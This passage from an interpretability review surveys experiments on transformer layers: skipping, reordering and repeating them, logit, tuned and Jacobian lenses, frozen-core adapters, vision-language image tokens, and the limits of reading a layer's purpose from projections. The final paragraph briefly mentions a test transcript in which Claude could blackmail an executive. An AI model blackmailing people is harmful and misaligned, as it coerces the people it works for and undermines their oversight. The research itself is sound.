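| 2 | Random order |
| 3 | Reverse order |
| 4 | All run in parallel once, and the results are averaged |
| 5 | Skipped |
| 6 | All replaced with copies of the centre layer |

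In most cases, performance declined gradually as the stretch of layers grew longer. Skipping the same percentage of layers had similar effects in the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama2. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order.

The exception was replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer, which quickly reduced performance to the level of guessing, much worse than having no middle layers. Sun and colleagues found that the repeated layer pushed the hidden states further and further from their usual range. So although the middle layers share a format for hidden states, they perform different computations. Geiping and colleagues cite this paper when they describe the middle layers as interchangeable, but it shows only that their order can be changed to some extent, not that one layer can replace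 the others.

A small example shows when the order of layers matters. Suppose a model has to compute (9 + 8) × 2. Layer A writes the sum, 17, into one coordinate of the state, and layer B reads that coordinate and writes twice its value into another. Both coordinates start at 0.

| Arrangement | Sum | Double |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 17 | 34 |
| A deleted | 0 | 0 |
| B, then A | 17 | 0 |
| In parallel, averaged | 8.5 | 0 |
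| In parallel, averaged, run twice | 17 | 8.5 |

If the two layers are reversed, A still has its effect but B does not, because B runs before A has produced anything to double. If most middle layers depended on one another like this, shuffling them would ruin the model's output. It doesn't, so many of them must add information that doesn't require the exact output of the previous layer.

Scores on the maths word problems and the science questions fell fastest under most rearrangements. With a few of its layers run in parallel, for example, Llama2-7B set up the right calculations for the total cost of some clothes but gave 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 and 42 × 3 as 142.

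Sun and colleagues suggest that looping the parallel layers helps because some layers contribute only once others have prepared their input, as B does in the second pass. Looping may also help by making up for the averaging of the layers' updates. With M layers in parallel, each update is scaled to 1/M of its usual size, and about M passes would restore it. This would explain why the best number of passes rose roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers. Adding up the updates instead of averaging them would help to separate the two explanations.

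The team also measured the cosine similarity between hidden states at different depths. In the 40-layer Llama2-13B, the states fell into four or five groups: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, a long middle, and the last one or two layers. In Pythia models of all sizes, the final group was a single layer. The groups at either end are much shorter than Claude's. Some similarity between layers is inevitable, though, because the residual stream carries most of each layer's vector forward to the next. A few coordinates with very large values can also make quite different states look alike.

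### Repeating layers

A gentler test is to copy layers without removing any. In 2020, Kao and colleagues lengthened the 12-layer BERT-base by inserting copies of its layers directly after the originals. The input was still decodable, and after fine-tuning, the longer models scored up to about 1 point higher on a reading-comprehension test (SQuAD 2.0) and 0.6 points higher on a test of logical inference (SNLI), but were hardly any better at classifying film reviews.

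These gains are weak evidence that repetition itself is useful. Fine-tuning could change each copy separately, so the longer BERT models had more trainable parameters. Each baseline was also an average of three runs, while the plotted results were single runs at many different lengths, and the best of many runs tends to beat an average. The copying started from the bottom, so a 15-layer model had two copies of each of the first three layers. If those layers converted tokens into a quite different format, a second pass through them should have hurt performance.

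Repeating layers improved a much larger model, Qwen2-72B, without any retraining. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) describes a version made in mid-2024 that runs a block of seven middle layers twice. It reached first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. In a shorter post under the name dnhkng (2026), *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, Ng adds that repeating a single layer did nothing and repeating too many made the model worse.

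Ng concludes that training forms circuits of several layers that work only as a whole. Ng searched for the best block using maths questions and a test of emotional intelligence rather than the leaderboard's own benchmarks, so the gain probably doesn't come only from picking a lucky block. But the best block length in one model is weak evidence that circuits have that length. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng asks whether the result was a fluke of Qwen2-72B and examines newer models, including Qwen3.5.

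Repeating layers can help or hurt performance. Sun and colleagues ran layers of Llama2-7B two or three times, and the modified models always scored below the original. Lad and colleagues repeated blocks of five layers, running each layer twice in a row. Repeating blocks in the second half of the model made predictions more confident, and benchmark scores rose when the block was around 80–90% of the way through the model. Lad and colleagues attribute this to the sharpening stage.

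*How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) distinguishes between looping a group of middle layers as a whole (5-6-7-5-6-7) and looping each layer before moving on (5-5-6-6-7-7). In the first pattern, layer 5 receives the output of layer 7. Ng repeated a whole block in this way, and the result suggests that the format of the hidden states stays compatible across the block. Lad and colleagues repeated single layers, which shows only that a layer can use its own output.

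### How much do the later layers contribute?

A layer may be easy to delete because it changes the hidden state very little. If it adds a vector only 5% as long as the state, removing it rotates the state by at most about 3 degrees, whatever format the layer uses.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured these contributions, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths word problems. The length of the layers' updates, relative to that of the state, was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and grew again only in the last few layers. Through most of the first half, the updates tended to point against the existing state, partly erasing it, while in the second half they tended to reinforce it.

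To find out which layers build on one another, the team skipped one layer, s, and measured how much the update of each later layer changed:

change(s, ℓ) = ‖Δ_ℓ − Δ′_ℓ‖ / ‖Δ_ℓ‖

Here Δ_ℓ is the normal update of layer ℓ, and Δ′_ℓ is its update after the skip. A value of 0 means that the skip doesn't change layer ℓ's update. They took the largest value over all positions and prompts to avoid missing layers that matter only occasionally.

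Skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed the updates made by later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, yet it affected the model's predictions about as much. The second-half layers therefore seem to compute things that matter for the predictions but that other layers don't build on.

The contrast was greater when the team skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. The effect must shrink somewhat with depth, because a layer can influence later tokens only through the attention blocks above it. But this model still has about 40 layers above its midpoint, so having fewer attention blocks above can't explain a sharp drop there.

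The logit lens's readouts also started to approach the final prediction at about the same depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities of the next token. This places Llama's most active layers earlier, in the first half of the network. The second half looks like a very long output stage, in which the last few layers still stand out.

IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes a pruning method that deletes the block of layers across which the hidden state changes direction least, then lightly retrains the model to repair the damage. Deeper layers changed the state less than shallower ones. According to Csordás and colleagues, removing half of a model's layers this way had little effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but made it worse at maths.

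### Do harder problems use more layers?

If later layers combine the results of earlier ones, then harder problems should make more use of them. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

d = Σ ℓ · e_ℓ / Σ e_ℓ

where e_ℓ is the effect of skipping layer ℓ on later tokens. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of steps in factual questions.

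They also fitted a linear map from each layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to each layer of the 14-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers instead of adding new kinds at the end. However, a linear map can fit most of a state well and still miss a small part that matters for hard problems.

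Curth and colleagues reached a somewhat different conclusion with their family stories, in which they could control the number of steps exactly. In some of the larger models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens began to show correct answers several layers earlier for short chains of relationships than for long ones. They also used a method that doesn't require a lens, replacing hidden states with ones from a slightly different story. By this measure, models generally used more layers to combine information when the chain was longer. The effect was clearer after fine-tuning on the task.

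Claude's arithmetic is harder to reconcile with an idle second half, because its intermediate results appeared one after another well past the midpoint. Csordás and colleagues erased the state at single tokens and found that the question's tokens stopped mattering after the middle layers. This is compatible with Claude's results, because the model might by then have copied the numbers to the last token and continued the calculation there. Their skipping test is harder to reconcile with Claude's results, because it includes effects at the same token. Llama may differ from Claude, or a few layers may do the calculation without changing the size of the updates much.

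### Retraining only the ends

If the middle layers have a general-purpose format, they might also be able to process data other than text, as long as new input and output layers convert it. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) tested this on the 12-layer GPT-2 in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*. They froze its attention and feed-forward blocks, replaced the embedding and unembedding matrices with new linear layers, and trained only these layers, the position embeddings and the normalization parameters. For small colour images, the trained parameters made up about 0.086% of the model.

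The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The third column is for a frozen core of random weights, and the fourth is for random weights whose mean and spread in each layer match GPT-2's. The last column is for transformers trained in full, several of which had only three layers because deeper ones were unstable on such small datasets.

| Task | GPT-2 core | Random core | Random core, matched spread | Fully trained |
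|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling strings of bits | 100 | 75.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Nested list operations (ListOps) | 38.4 | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.0 | 91.7 | 97.2 | 99.1 |
| Small images (CIFAR-10) | 68.2 | 61.7 | 56.5 | 70.3 |
| The same images in grey, pixel by pixel | 38.6 | 36.1 | 33.1 | 42 |
| Protein folds | 12.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 9 |

GPT-2's core came close to full training on most tasks and beat the random core on all of these. But the random core did surprisingly well, so the trained parts and the architecture account for much of the performance. On the first three tasks, giving the random weights the same spread as GPT-2's closed most of the gap between the two cores. Only the image and protein results suggest that GPT-2 had learned much from text that helped with other kinds of data.

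Later work undermined Lu and colleagues' comparison with full training. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) found that Lu and colleagues had used one learning rate, 0.001, for almost all tasks. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and this value was just below the point where full training breaks down. Rothermel and colleagues reran four tasks with a wide range of learning rates and chose the best using separate validation data. They also fixed the code for ListOps, which had cut off long inputs and left out the closing brackets, making the task impossible to solve properly.

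| Model | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random core, frozen | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-2 core, frozen | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random start, fully trained | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-2 start, fully trained | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Full training now scored highest on every task, by more than 11 points on two of them. GPT-2's core still beat the random one, by 0.5 to 10.5 points. So the middle of a language model is somewhat useful for other data, but retraining only the ends doesn't match training the whole model on the task.

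Neither paper quite tests the adapter hypothesis, because the experiments also retrained the normalization parameters, a small part of every layer, including those in the core. These parameters mattered a lot. With only the output layer trained, Lu and colleagues' model got 25% on CIFAR-10. Training the normalization parameters as well raised this to 54%, adding the input layer raised it to 60%, and adding the position embeddings raised it to 68%.

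The other problem is that the first and last transformer layers stayed frozen. If these layers are the adapters, pieces of images had to pass through an adapter for text. A better test would retrain the first few and last few layers and keep the middle layers frozen.

The evidence on the output side is more direct. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained new linear classifiers on the frozen states of language models, taken from different layers and different points within each layer. A normalization step 60% of the way through was a good general choice. It beat the last layer in most evaluations and achieved 86% of the gain available from choosing the best location for each task. An output adapter would explain this, because a new classifier doesn't need a format designed to score the next token. The 60%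 figure also suggests that conversion to this format begins well before the last few layers.

### Models with a separate entrance and exit

Some developers build the division into the architecture. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a model in which each task has its own entry and exit blocks, and a shared core runs repeatedly between them. The looped model by Geiping and colleagues uses the same design for general text. Its entry and exit layers together have about 1.5 billion parameters, as many as its four-layer core.

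Each pass through the core takes in the state left by the previous pass and the output of the entry block. The first pass has no previous state, so it starts from random numbers. Supplying the entry block's output on every pass helps the core converge to a state that depends on the text instead of the random start. During training, the number of passes varied randomly around an average of 32, so the exit block learned to decode the state after many different numbers of passes.

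That makes the exit block a possible lens. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, applied it to the state after every layer of the core and compared it with the logit lens, which skips the exit block. The model had to answer short arithmetic questions such as (9 + 8) × 2 without writing out any steps. The two lenses gave very different readouts of the same states:

| Layer of the core | Logit lens | Exit block |
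|---|---|---|
| First | "5", "3", "1", "answer", "None" | "answer", "answers", "tru", "clarification", "spa" |
| Fourth | "inc", "unity", "friendships", "igne", "impulse" | "6", "5", "1", "7", "2" |

Across 100 questions, almost none of the logit lens's top tokens at the fourth layer were numbers, while nearly all of the exit block's were. This pattern was reversed at the first two layers. With either lens, the rank of the model's final answer rose and fell on every pass, whereas in ordinary transformers it improves fairly smoothly.

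For the fourth layer, the exit block's readout is more reliable than the logit lens's, because the model passes this layer's output to the exit block when the loop ends. The readout is therefore the answer the model would give if the loop stopped there. The logit lens produces nonsense at this layer because W_U can't decode the state's numbers directly, not because the state lacks them. The exit block's readout is less reliable for the first three layers, because the block never received their output in training.

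The exit block may also do more than decode. It has two full transformer layers, with attention to earlier tokens, so it could finish a calculation the core left incomplete. A tuned lens can mislead in a similar way, but it uses only one state at a time.

The team then looked for signs that the model works in steps by tracking the intermediate and final results for 67 questions it had answered correctly, using the third layer for the logit lens and the fourth for the exit block. Both results rose quickly in the ranking during the first few passes, whereas the intermediate result should have risen first if the model had computed it first. Increasing the number of passes from 4 to 32 raised accuracy on maths word problems only from 3.1% to 4.9%, compared with at least 24.9% when the model could write out its reasoning. The steps may still exist in a form that neither lens detects, and swapping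 states between different questions would be a better way to look for them.

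## Do the same layer roles appear in models that process images or sound?

The lenses for language models rely on a vocabulary shared by input and output, which images and sound lack. A vision transformer cuts a picture into small squares called patches and converts each one into a vector. In the image model DINOv2-S, a patch is 14 by 14 pixels with three colour values each, and a linear map turns these 588 numbers into a vector of length 384. No table has a row for every possible patch, so there are no rows to compare a hidden state with. The output is usually not a patch either, but a class label or a caption, for example.

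Researchers therefore need another decoder. A model that turns pixels or sound into words also has to convert between formats somewhere, which makes adapters more plausible.

### Recovering the pixels

One can decode an image model's hidden state by searching for a picture that produces it. Mahendran and Vedaldi did this in 2015 with convolutional networks, the standard image models of the time. They adjusted the pixels of a picture x by gradient descent to minimize

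‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + λ · R(x)

where Φ gives the features at the chosen layer, x₀ is the original picture, and R penalizes pictures that look unnatural. Several layers turned out to retain photographically accurate information, with varying tolerance for changes in position and lighting.

The penalty is used because many pictures can have nearly the same features. In DINOv2-S, the first linear map alone reduces each patch from 588 numbers to 384, so a patch can change in at least 204 independent ways without changing its vector. Some of the detail in a reconstruction may therefore come from the penalty.

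Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, measured the loss of detail by comparing DINOv2-S's hidden states for a photograph and a distorted copy. They checked whether the differences were larger for distortions that people found worse. The correlation with human scores was 0.784 after the first of the 12 layers and 0.742 at the output.

They then used a version of the Jacobian lens that doesn't need a vocabulary. They computed the Jacobian J of the model's final summary vector with respect to a patch's state, then averaged JᵀJ to measure how strongly each direction in the state affects the output. Keeping only the 64 most influential of the 384 directions raised the first layer's correlation to 0.850. The same method gave correlations of 0.803 for the patch embeddings, 0.816 for the second layer, and at most 0.780 for later layers.

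So the first layer adds something useful, probably by giving each patch information about its surroundings, and later layers gradually lose fine detail. But people judging distortions care about local detail, so this test favours early layers. An object recognition test might well favour late ones.

### Using the rest of the model as a decoder

Some transformers have two parts, an encoder that processes the whole input and a decoder that writes the output while attending to the encoder's last layer. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, gave the decoder the states from an earlier encoder layer i instead:

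DecoderLens(w, i) = Dec(norm(Enc(w)_i))

Here w is the input. The readout is a whole text rather than a ranked list of tokens, and the method requires no training. In Whisper, the encoder receives speech and the decoder transcribes it. The middle encoder layers already gave approximately correct transcriptions, so their states must be fairly close to the format that the decoder normally receives, although the input was sound.

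The text model Flan-T5 shows the progression in more detail. Langedijk and colleagues asked a version with 24 encoder layers, "What is the capital of Colombia?"

| Encoder layer | Decoder's output |
|---|---|
| 0 | What |
| 3 and 8 | What is the capital of Colombia? |
| 12 | The capital of Colombia is Bogotá. |
| 16 | Colombians are a very friendly people. |
| 19 | Buenos Aires |
| 21 | colombia |
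| 24 | bogota |

The early layers give back the input, as they do with the logit lens in some language models. The answer then appears, disappears and returns in later layers. Across 193 countries, an intermediate layer was better than the top layer at finding the capital city at all three model sizes when the prompts used normal capitalization, but the top layer was best when the prompts were lowercase. The tokenizer splits 188 of the lowercase country names, compared with 87 of the capitalized ones, so the model may need more layers to assemble the name before it can find the capital city.

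A decoder can also make a state look more informative than it is. The team trained a small model with six encoder layers to find values that make a logical formula true. Its decoder wrote well-formed answers even when given random noise, so only correct answers count as evidence. About 29% of well-formed answers are correct by chance. Answers decoded from the first two encoder layers were correct no more often than that, but those from layers 3 and 4 were. For a formula that requires exactly one of two variables to be false, the answer from layer 3 made both false, as if each variable had been handled separately, and the answer from layer 4 was correct.

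This suggests that earlier layers process local information and later layers combine it. The failure of the first two layers is harder to interpret, because the decoder never learned to use their format.

The Diffusion Lens (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to the text encoder, the part of a text-to-image model that processes the prompt. It passes the output of a middle layer to the image generator, so the readout is a picture. Scenes with several objects took more layers to form than simple ones, and uncommon things took more layers than common ones. This suggests that the encoder is still processing the prompt after the first few layers.

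### Image tokens inside a language model

A vision-language model usually consists of an image encoder, a small network called a connector, and a language model. The connector converts the encoder's final state for each image patch into a vector of the length the language model uses. The language model then processes these vectors, called image tokens, as if they were word embeddings. Image tokens don't correspond to vocabulary entries, but W_U can still multiply their hidden states. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that image tokens normally come before the question, and that causal attention prevents them from using later tokens. Their readouts therefore depend only on the image.

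Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied the logit lens to image tokens in LLaVA 1.5. The decoded tokens increasingly matched the picture's content in deeper layers, although LLaVA's training included no prediction targets at those positions.

Information about an object was also local to its part of the image. Neo and colleagues replaced an object's tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of the 576 image tokens, with an average image token. LLaVA then left the object out of 72% of the descriptions that had mentioned it, and gave wrong answers to 87% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

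Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *LatentLens* that image tokens resemble language from the start, though they don't resemble the rows of either embedding table. The logit lens seems to show a resemblance to language only in the later layers. LatentLens compares an image token's state with the states that the same language model computes for words in about 3 million picture captions. For a patch showing a church tower, the closest match might be "clocks" in the caption "stone tower with gold clocks".

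GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five closest words fitted the picture. On average across 15 models and all the layers tested, it found at least one fitting word for 68% of image tokens with this lens, 32% when the lens used the input embeddings, and 24% with the logit lens. The tuned lens did no better than the logit lens.

This comparison somewhat favours LatentLens, because words from picture captions are more likely to fit a picture than arbitrary vocabulary entries are. The advantage also varied a lot. The lens reached 86% on Molmo-7B-D but only 33–35% on two models with more than 30 billion parameters.

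Image tokens entering the language model were usually most similar to text states from its middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16. In one model, the closest text states always came from layer 16, whichever layer the image token came from. The image tokens also changed little from layer to layer.

The adapter hypothesis explains this well. If the first layers convert word fragments into a shared format, they have little left to convert when an image arrives in roughly that format. In nine of the models, Krojer and colleagues trained only the connector and froze everything else, and a linear connector worked about as well as a more complex one. So a linear map was roughly enough to convert the image encoder's last states into the language model's middle format. This held even for DINOv2, which had learned from images without any text.

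A different lens also finds words in the earliest image tokens. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, looked for attention heads that vision-language models use to transcribe written words in pictures. When they forced these heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing, the model wrote "feathers". They then added up the heads' weights and applied the logit lens to M h instead of h, where

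M = Σ W_O · W_V

The product W_O · W_V determines what each head writes when it attends to a state. The lens gave sensible labels from layer 0 of the language model, where the logit lens gave mostly noise. Most of these heads are in late layers, but their weights can decode a state that has only just entered the language model.

Feucht and colleagues also used directions from the lens to edit the model's representation of an image. After they replaced "ant" with "iPod", Qwen3-VL-2B described a glossy, reddish-brown iPod resting on a plant stem, which kept the ant's colour and surroundings. But because they made the edit at every layer, it doesn't show that the model uses the layer-0 content in that form.

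When a picture contains writing, a decoded token can again reflect either the input or the model's prediction of what comes next. At an image token showing the word "couch", LatentLens gave "couch", while the logit lens gave "potato". The language model was apparently continuing the text in the picture, even though its predictions at image tokens are never output.

### Jacobian lenses from pixels to answers

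The Jacobian lens can map between hidden states that differ in format, or even in vector length. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, used it to decode an image encoder's hidden states directly into words. They averaged the effect of a small change at an image patch on the language model's final states at the text positions, passing gradients back through the whole language model and the connector.

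When the hidden states were decoded directly, words such as "photo" and "image" ranked near the top for almost every picture, so the average state over a set of other pictures was subtracted first.

In a test of Qwen3-VL-8B on 128 pictures of 32 kinds of object, the object's name became more readable towards the end of the image encoder and stayed readable through the connector. It became less readable at the start of the language model, but by the end it was more readable than before.

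The dip in the language model's first layers probably comes at least partly from the lens, since two other lenses found legible content there. Huang and Wang averaged over patches when they fitted the lens in the encoder, but in the language model they gave equal weight to image tokens, text and formatting tokens. If image and text states have different formats in the early layers, that average may decode image tokens badly. The dip could also arise because the first layers convert the image tokens a second time. Distance from the output can't explain it, because the encoder is even further away. Fitting a lens on image tokens alone would help to show how much of the dip comes from the lens.

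The bands of layers also differed between models. Across nine models from three families, the final answer became readable mainly in the middle and later layers. In Qwen3-VL and DeepSeek-VL2, the arrangement of the lens directions also changed with depth, somewhat as it does in Claude. In Gemma 3, the arrangement stayed similar through much of the language model, so the answer can become readable late in a model without such clear boundaries between bands of layers.

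The end of an image encoder doesn't look much like an output adapter. Odonnat and colleagues, whose new classifiers worked well on hidden states from 60% of the way through language models, also tested 15 image models. In those, classifiers most often worked best on hidden states from inside the final layer's feed-forward block. An encoder built to produce a useful description doesn't have to predict a next token, so it may not need a final conversion. Earlier layers sometimes gave better results, especially on images unlike ordinary photographs, such as quick line drawings.

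### Does the internal format follow the output?

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues suggest why Claude's middle layers decode so well into words. A language model can act only by producing tokens, so storing intermediate results in a format close to the vocabulary is convenient. If that is right, a language model that can also generate images might develop a visual component in its middle layers. Their rival explanation is that most of the model's input is also text.

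Image classifiers help separate these explanations because their input is never text. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, studied 19 vision transformers trained only to sort pictures into 1,000 classes. Each model's final matrix has one row per class, so it can replace W_U in a Jacobian lens. This gives each class a direction in the hidden state, like a word's direction in a language model.

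They fitted a rotation between the two sets of directions using some class names, then tested it on others. Adding a language model's rotated direction for a class to the image patches multiplied the odds of that class, relative to the others, by about 20. Moving directions from classifiers to language models worked about as well, and the effect was positive for all 437 pairs of models. On a log scale, though, the effect was only 20–23% as strong as with the receiving model's own directions, and in the classifiers, closely related classes also received about two-thirds of it.

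DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 learn without class labels. Their hidden states are arranged somewhat like those of language models, but their lens directions, which came from classifiers added after training, are not. Murphy and Brostow counted how many of each word's ten nearest neighbours two models shared. The overlap with language models was 0.140, lower than the 0.174 they got with randomized layers.

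The contrast fits the idea that the output shapes the format, and the success with classifiers counts somewhat against the rival explanation. But this is weak evidence for the conjecture, because the lens directions depend on the output by definition. Models with different outputs could have different lens directions even if they stored intermediate results in the same way.

Qwen3-VL can't settle the question because it takes images as input but outputs only text. A better test would compare two models with the same architecture and the same mix of image and text inputs, where only one also learns to generate images. If the conjecture is right, the middle layers of the image-generating model should contain directions for things like shapes and layouts that a lens ending in the image output can decode but a text lens can't.

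Those directions would also have to affect the model's written answers. For example, changing one should alter its answer when asked which of two objects is on the left. If the model that outputs only text used the same directions, the pictures in the input would be enough to explain them. If the directions appeared only in the last layers before an image, they would look more like part of an output adapter than a format that the middle layers share.

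## When does a projection fail to show what a layer is for?

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where a philosophy student gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and applied the logit lens. "Steward" ranked highly at several layers before the last layer gave "co", presumably the start of "copilot". These readouts show only that one can decode "steward" from those states. The layers where it ranks highly may not have added it, and later layers may not use it, so the readouts don't establish that the middle layers produce a gender stereotype and the last layer corrects it.

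### Readable but unused

Suppose a model has to name a country's capital, and its hidden state at layer ℓ encodes the country twice, as the numbers r and u. Each is 1 for France and −1 for China. With the logit lens, "France" scores r and "China" scores −r, while u affects neither score. A later layer adds 4u to the score of "Paris" and subtracts 4u from the score of "Beijing".

| Hidden state (r, u) | Top token at layer ℓ | Model's answer |
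|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), unchanged | France | Paris |
| (0, 1), r removed | None (a tie) | Paris |
| (−1, 1), r swapped | China | Paris |
| (1, −1), u swapped | France | Beijing |
| (−1, −1), whole state replaced | China | Beijing |

The first readout is accurate because the state encodes France, but the model computes its answer entirely from u. Removing or swapping r shows this, since it changes the readout but not the answer.

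Lincroft and colleagues' tool lets users copy a whole hidden state from one prompt into another, a technique called activation patching. In their example, the top token decoded from the layer-20 state at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower is "France", and "Paris" is third. Copying that state into the same layer of "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The state is therefore enough to change the answer, but the experiment doesn't show that the decoded directions are responsible, because everything else in the state was copied too.

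An unchanged answer can also mislead. If the later layer used both numbers, adding 2(r + u) to "Paris" and subtracting it from "Beijing", removing r would still leave "Paris" on top, but swapping r would cancel the preference for "Paris". When the model has a second copy of a number, a swap can therefore reveal a role that a removal misses.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment with Spanish passages in which the readouts alone could not show which tasks depended on the "Spanish" direction at the question's tokens. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often when Claude answered questions about the language and when it continued the passage. Replacing the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one at those tokens changed Claude's answers but not its continuation, and Claude still detected a French sentence inserted into the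 Spanish text.

### Used but unreadable

A model can also use information that never appears in the readouts. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to continue text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at roughly the right column, so it must have tracked their length. Yet the readouts contained no numbers, and swapping the lens directions of numbers in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks.

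When Claude was asked how long a line was, the lens showed numbers at 20 positions in the same text, and Claude answered 46. After the swap, it answered 65. When Claude was asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S". The results were similar across eleven passages. The count was available in every case, but the lens could detect it only when the model had to report it or work with it further.

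A readout can also change a lot while the model's encoding of the text changes little. The team told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, and did the same for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. The name of the imagined property rose by several standard deviations in the readouts. A linear probe for the property itself, with the lens directions removed, moved by about one standard deviation at most, compared with three to six for text that really had the property. A real past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six, but "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. So a word near the top of a readout may come from an instruction rather than from the model's analysis of the text.

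### One token with two roles

Even when the model uses a decoded direction, the token doesn't show what the model uses it for. In another experiment, Claude read a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, then had to name either that country or a different one. The team removed the lens direction for "France" at one of two depths, and repeated this for 63 such items.

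Removing the direction for "France" at 75% to 92% of depth made Claude less likely to say "France", whether it was told to name France or a different country. Removing it at 38% to 54% barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it wrongly say "France" about five times as often when it had to name a different country. Removing the direction for another country had a much smaller effect. The direction therefore helps the model avoid the word at the earlier depth and say it at the later one. Readouts that show "France" at both depths don't reveal this difference.

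### The state and the layer's own update

A readout after a layer reflects everything that has accumulated in the residual stream. Suppose "Mars" scores 6 and "red" scores 3 before a layer, and the layer subtracts 1 from "Mars" and adds 1 to "red". "Mars" still leads by 5 to 4, so the readout gives "Mars", although the layer shifted the scores toward "red".

To assign a role to the layer, one has to decode what it added. With the logit lens this is simple, apart from normalization: subtracting the scores before the layer from the scores after it leaves W_U · f_ℓ(h_ℓ), the layer's own contribution. The Jacobian lens has a different matrix at each depth, so the difference has two parts:

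W_U · [J_{ℓ+1} · f_ℓ(h_ℓ) + (J_{ℓ+1} − J_ℓ) · h_ℓ]

The second part can change the ranking even if the layer adds nothing to this state, because J_ℓ already includes the layer's average effect and J_{ℓ+1} does not. The tuned lens has the same problem, and its learned constant also changes between layers. A fairer comparison decodes both states with the same matrix, such as J_{ℓ+1}.

The decoded update shows what a layer writes but not what it responds to. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) separates the two in a transformer designed to be easy to interpret. Each feed-forward unit combines two values between 0 and 1, so it can become active for "A and B" or for "A and not B". After training, 78% of these values were clear detectors of particular contexts, but only about half decoded to a recognisable category of tokens. The concepts without a readable name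 were mostly abstract ones in the middle layers. The proportions may differ in ordinary transformers, but a layer can clearly have a specific function even when its update doesn't decode to recognisable tokens.

When decoding a component's output doesn't show what the component is for, decoding its input as well can help. Gurnee and colleagues did this with a transcoder, a sparse imitation of a feed-forward block whose features each have an input direction and an output direction. One feature's output decoded to "eau", French for "water", and to fragments that begin with "ea". From the output alone, the feature seems simply to promote a token. But its input decoded to "water" in several languages together with common French words, which suggests that it translates the concept into French. This interpretation comes from the weights, so an intervention would still have to confirm it.

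### Agreement at the last layer is guaranteed

At the final layer, L, the logit lens and a Jacobian lens that targets the final state both reduce to the model's own output step, and the tuned lens learns to match it. All three would therefore agree with the model's output at this layer even if the model were untrained.

Some agreement just before the end is guaranteed too. If the remaining layers add a vector v to the state, then, leaving normalization aside, token a's lead over token b changes by

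(u_a − u_b) · v

where u_a and u_b are their rows of W_U. This change can't exceed the length of u_a − u_b times the length of v. With lengths of 1 and 3, a token that leads by 5 must still lead by at least 2 at the output. The readout then matches the output because little remains to be added, whatever the last layers do.

A control would show how much agreement to expect from this alone. One could subtract random vectors from the final state, each the same length as one of the model's late updates, and decode the result after each step. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions barely affect any particular token's score, so the model's final prediction should stay on top for many steps back. If the real readouts switch to that prediction much more abruptly, the late updates must point specifically towards it. Subtracting late updates taken from other texts would be a stricter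 control, because those updates include whatever the late layers add to every text.

The guaranteed match can also hide late changes. Curth and colleagues found that in almost all their models, the probability of family words fell again in the last layers, while the readout's entropy rose. For stories with ten steps, Phi-4-Reasoning's readouts were right up to 50% of the time in intermediate layers, but its output was right only 10% of the time. The output was often a blank to fill in, which Curth and colleagues suspect is partly because they didn't use the model's chat format. If so, the last layers changed what kind of text the model was writing, and their agreement with the output doesn't show this.

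Gurnee and colleagues say they chose their late boundary, at 92%, somewhat post hoc, without a principled definition of where intermediate computation ends and output begins. Next-token predictions sometimes also appear in the middle layers.

### Single tokens without relations

A standard lens has one direction per token, so words that span several tokens appear in pieces. In a transcript where Claude could blackmail an executive, the Jacobian lens gave "black" and "ext" at a position where a reader would want "blackmail". When the intermediate concept was photosynthesis, the best it gave was "phot".

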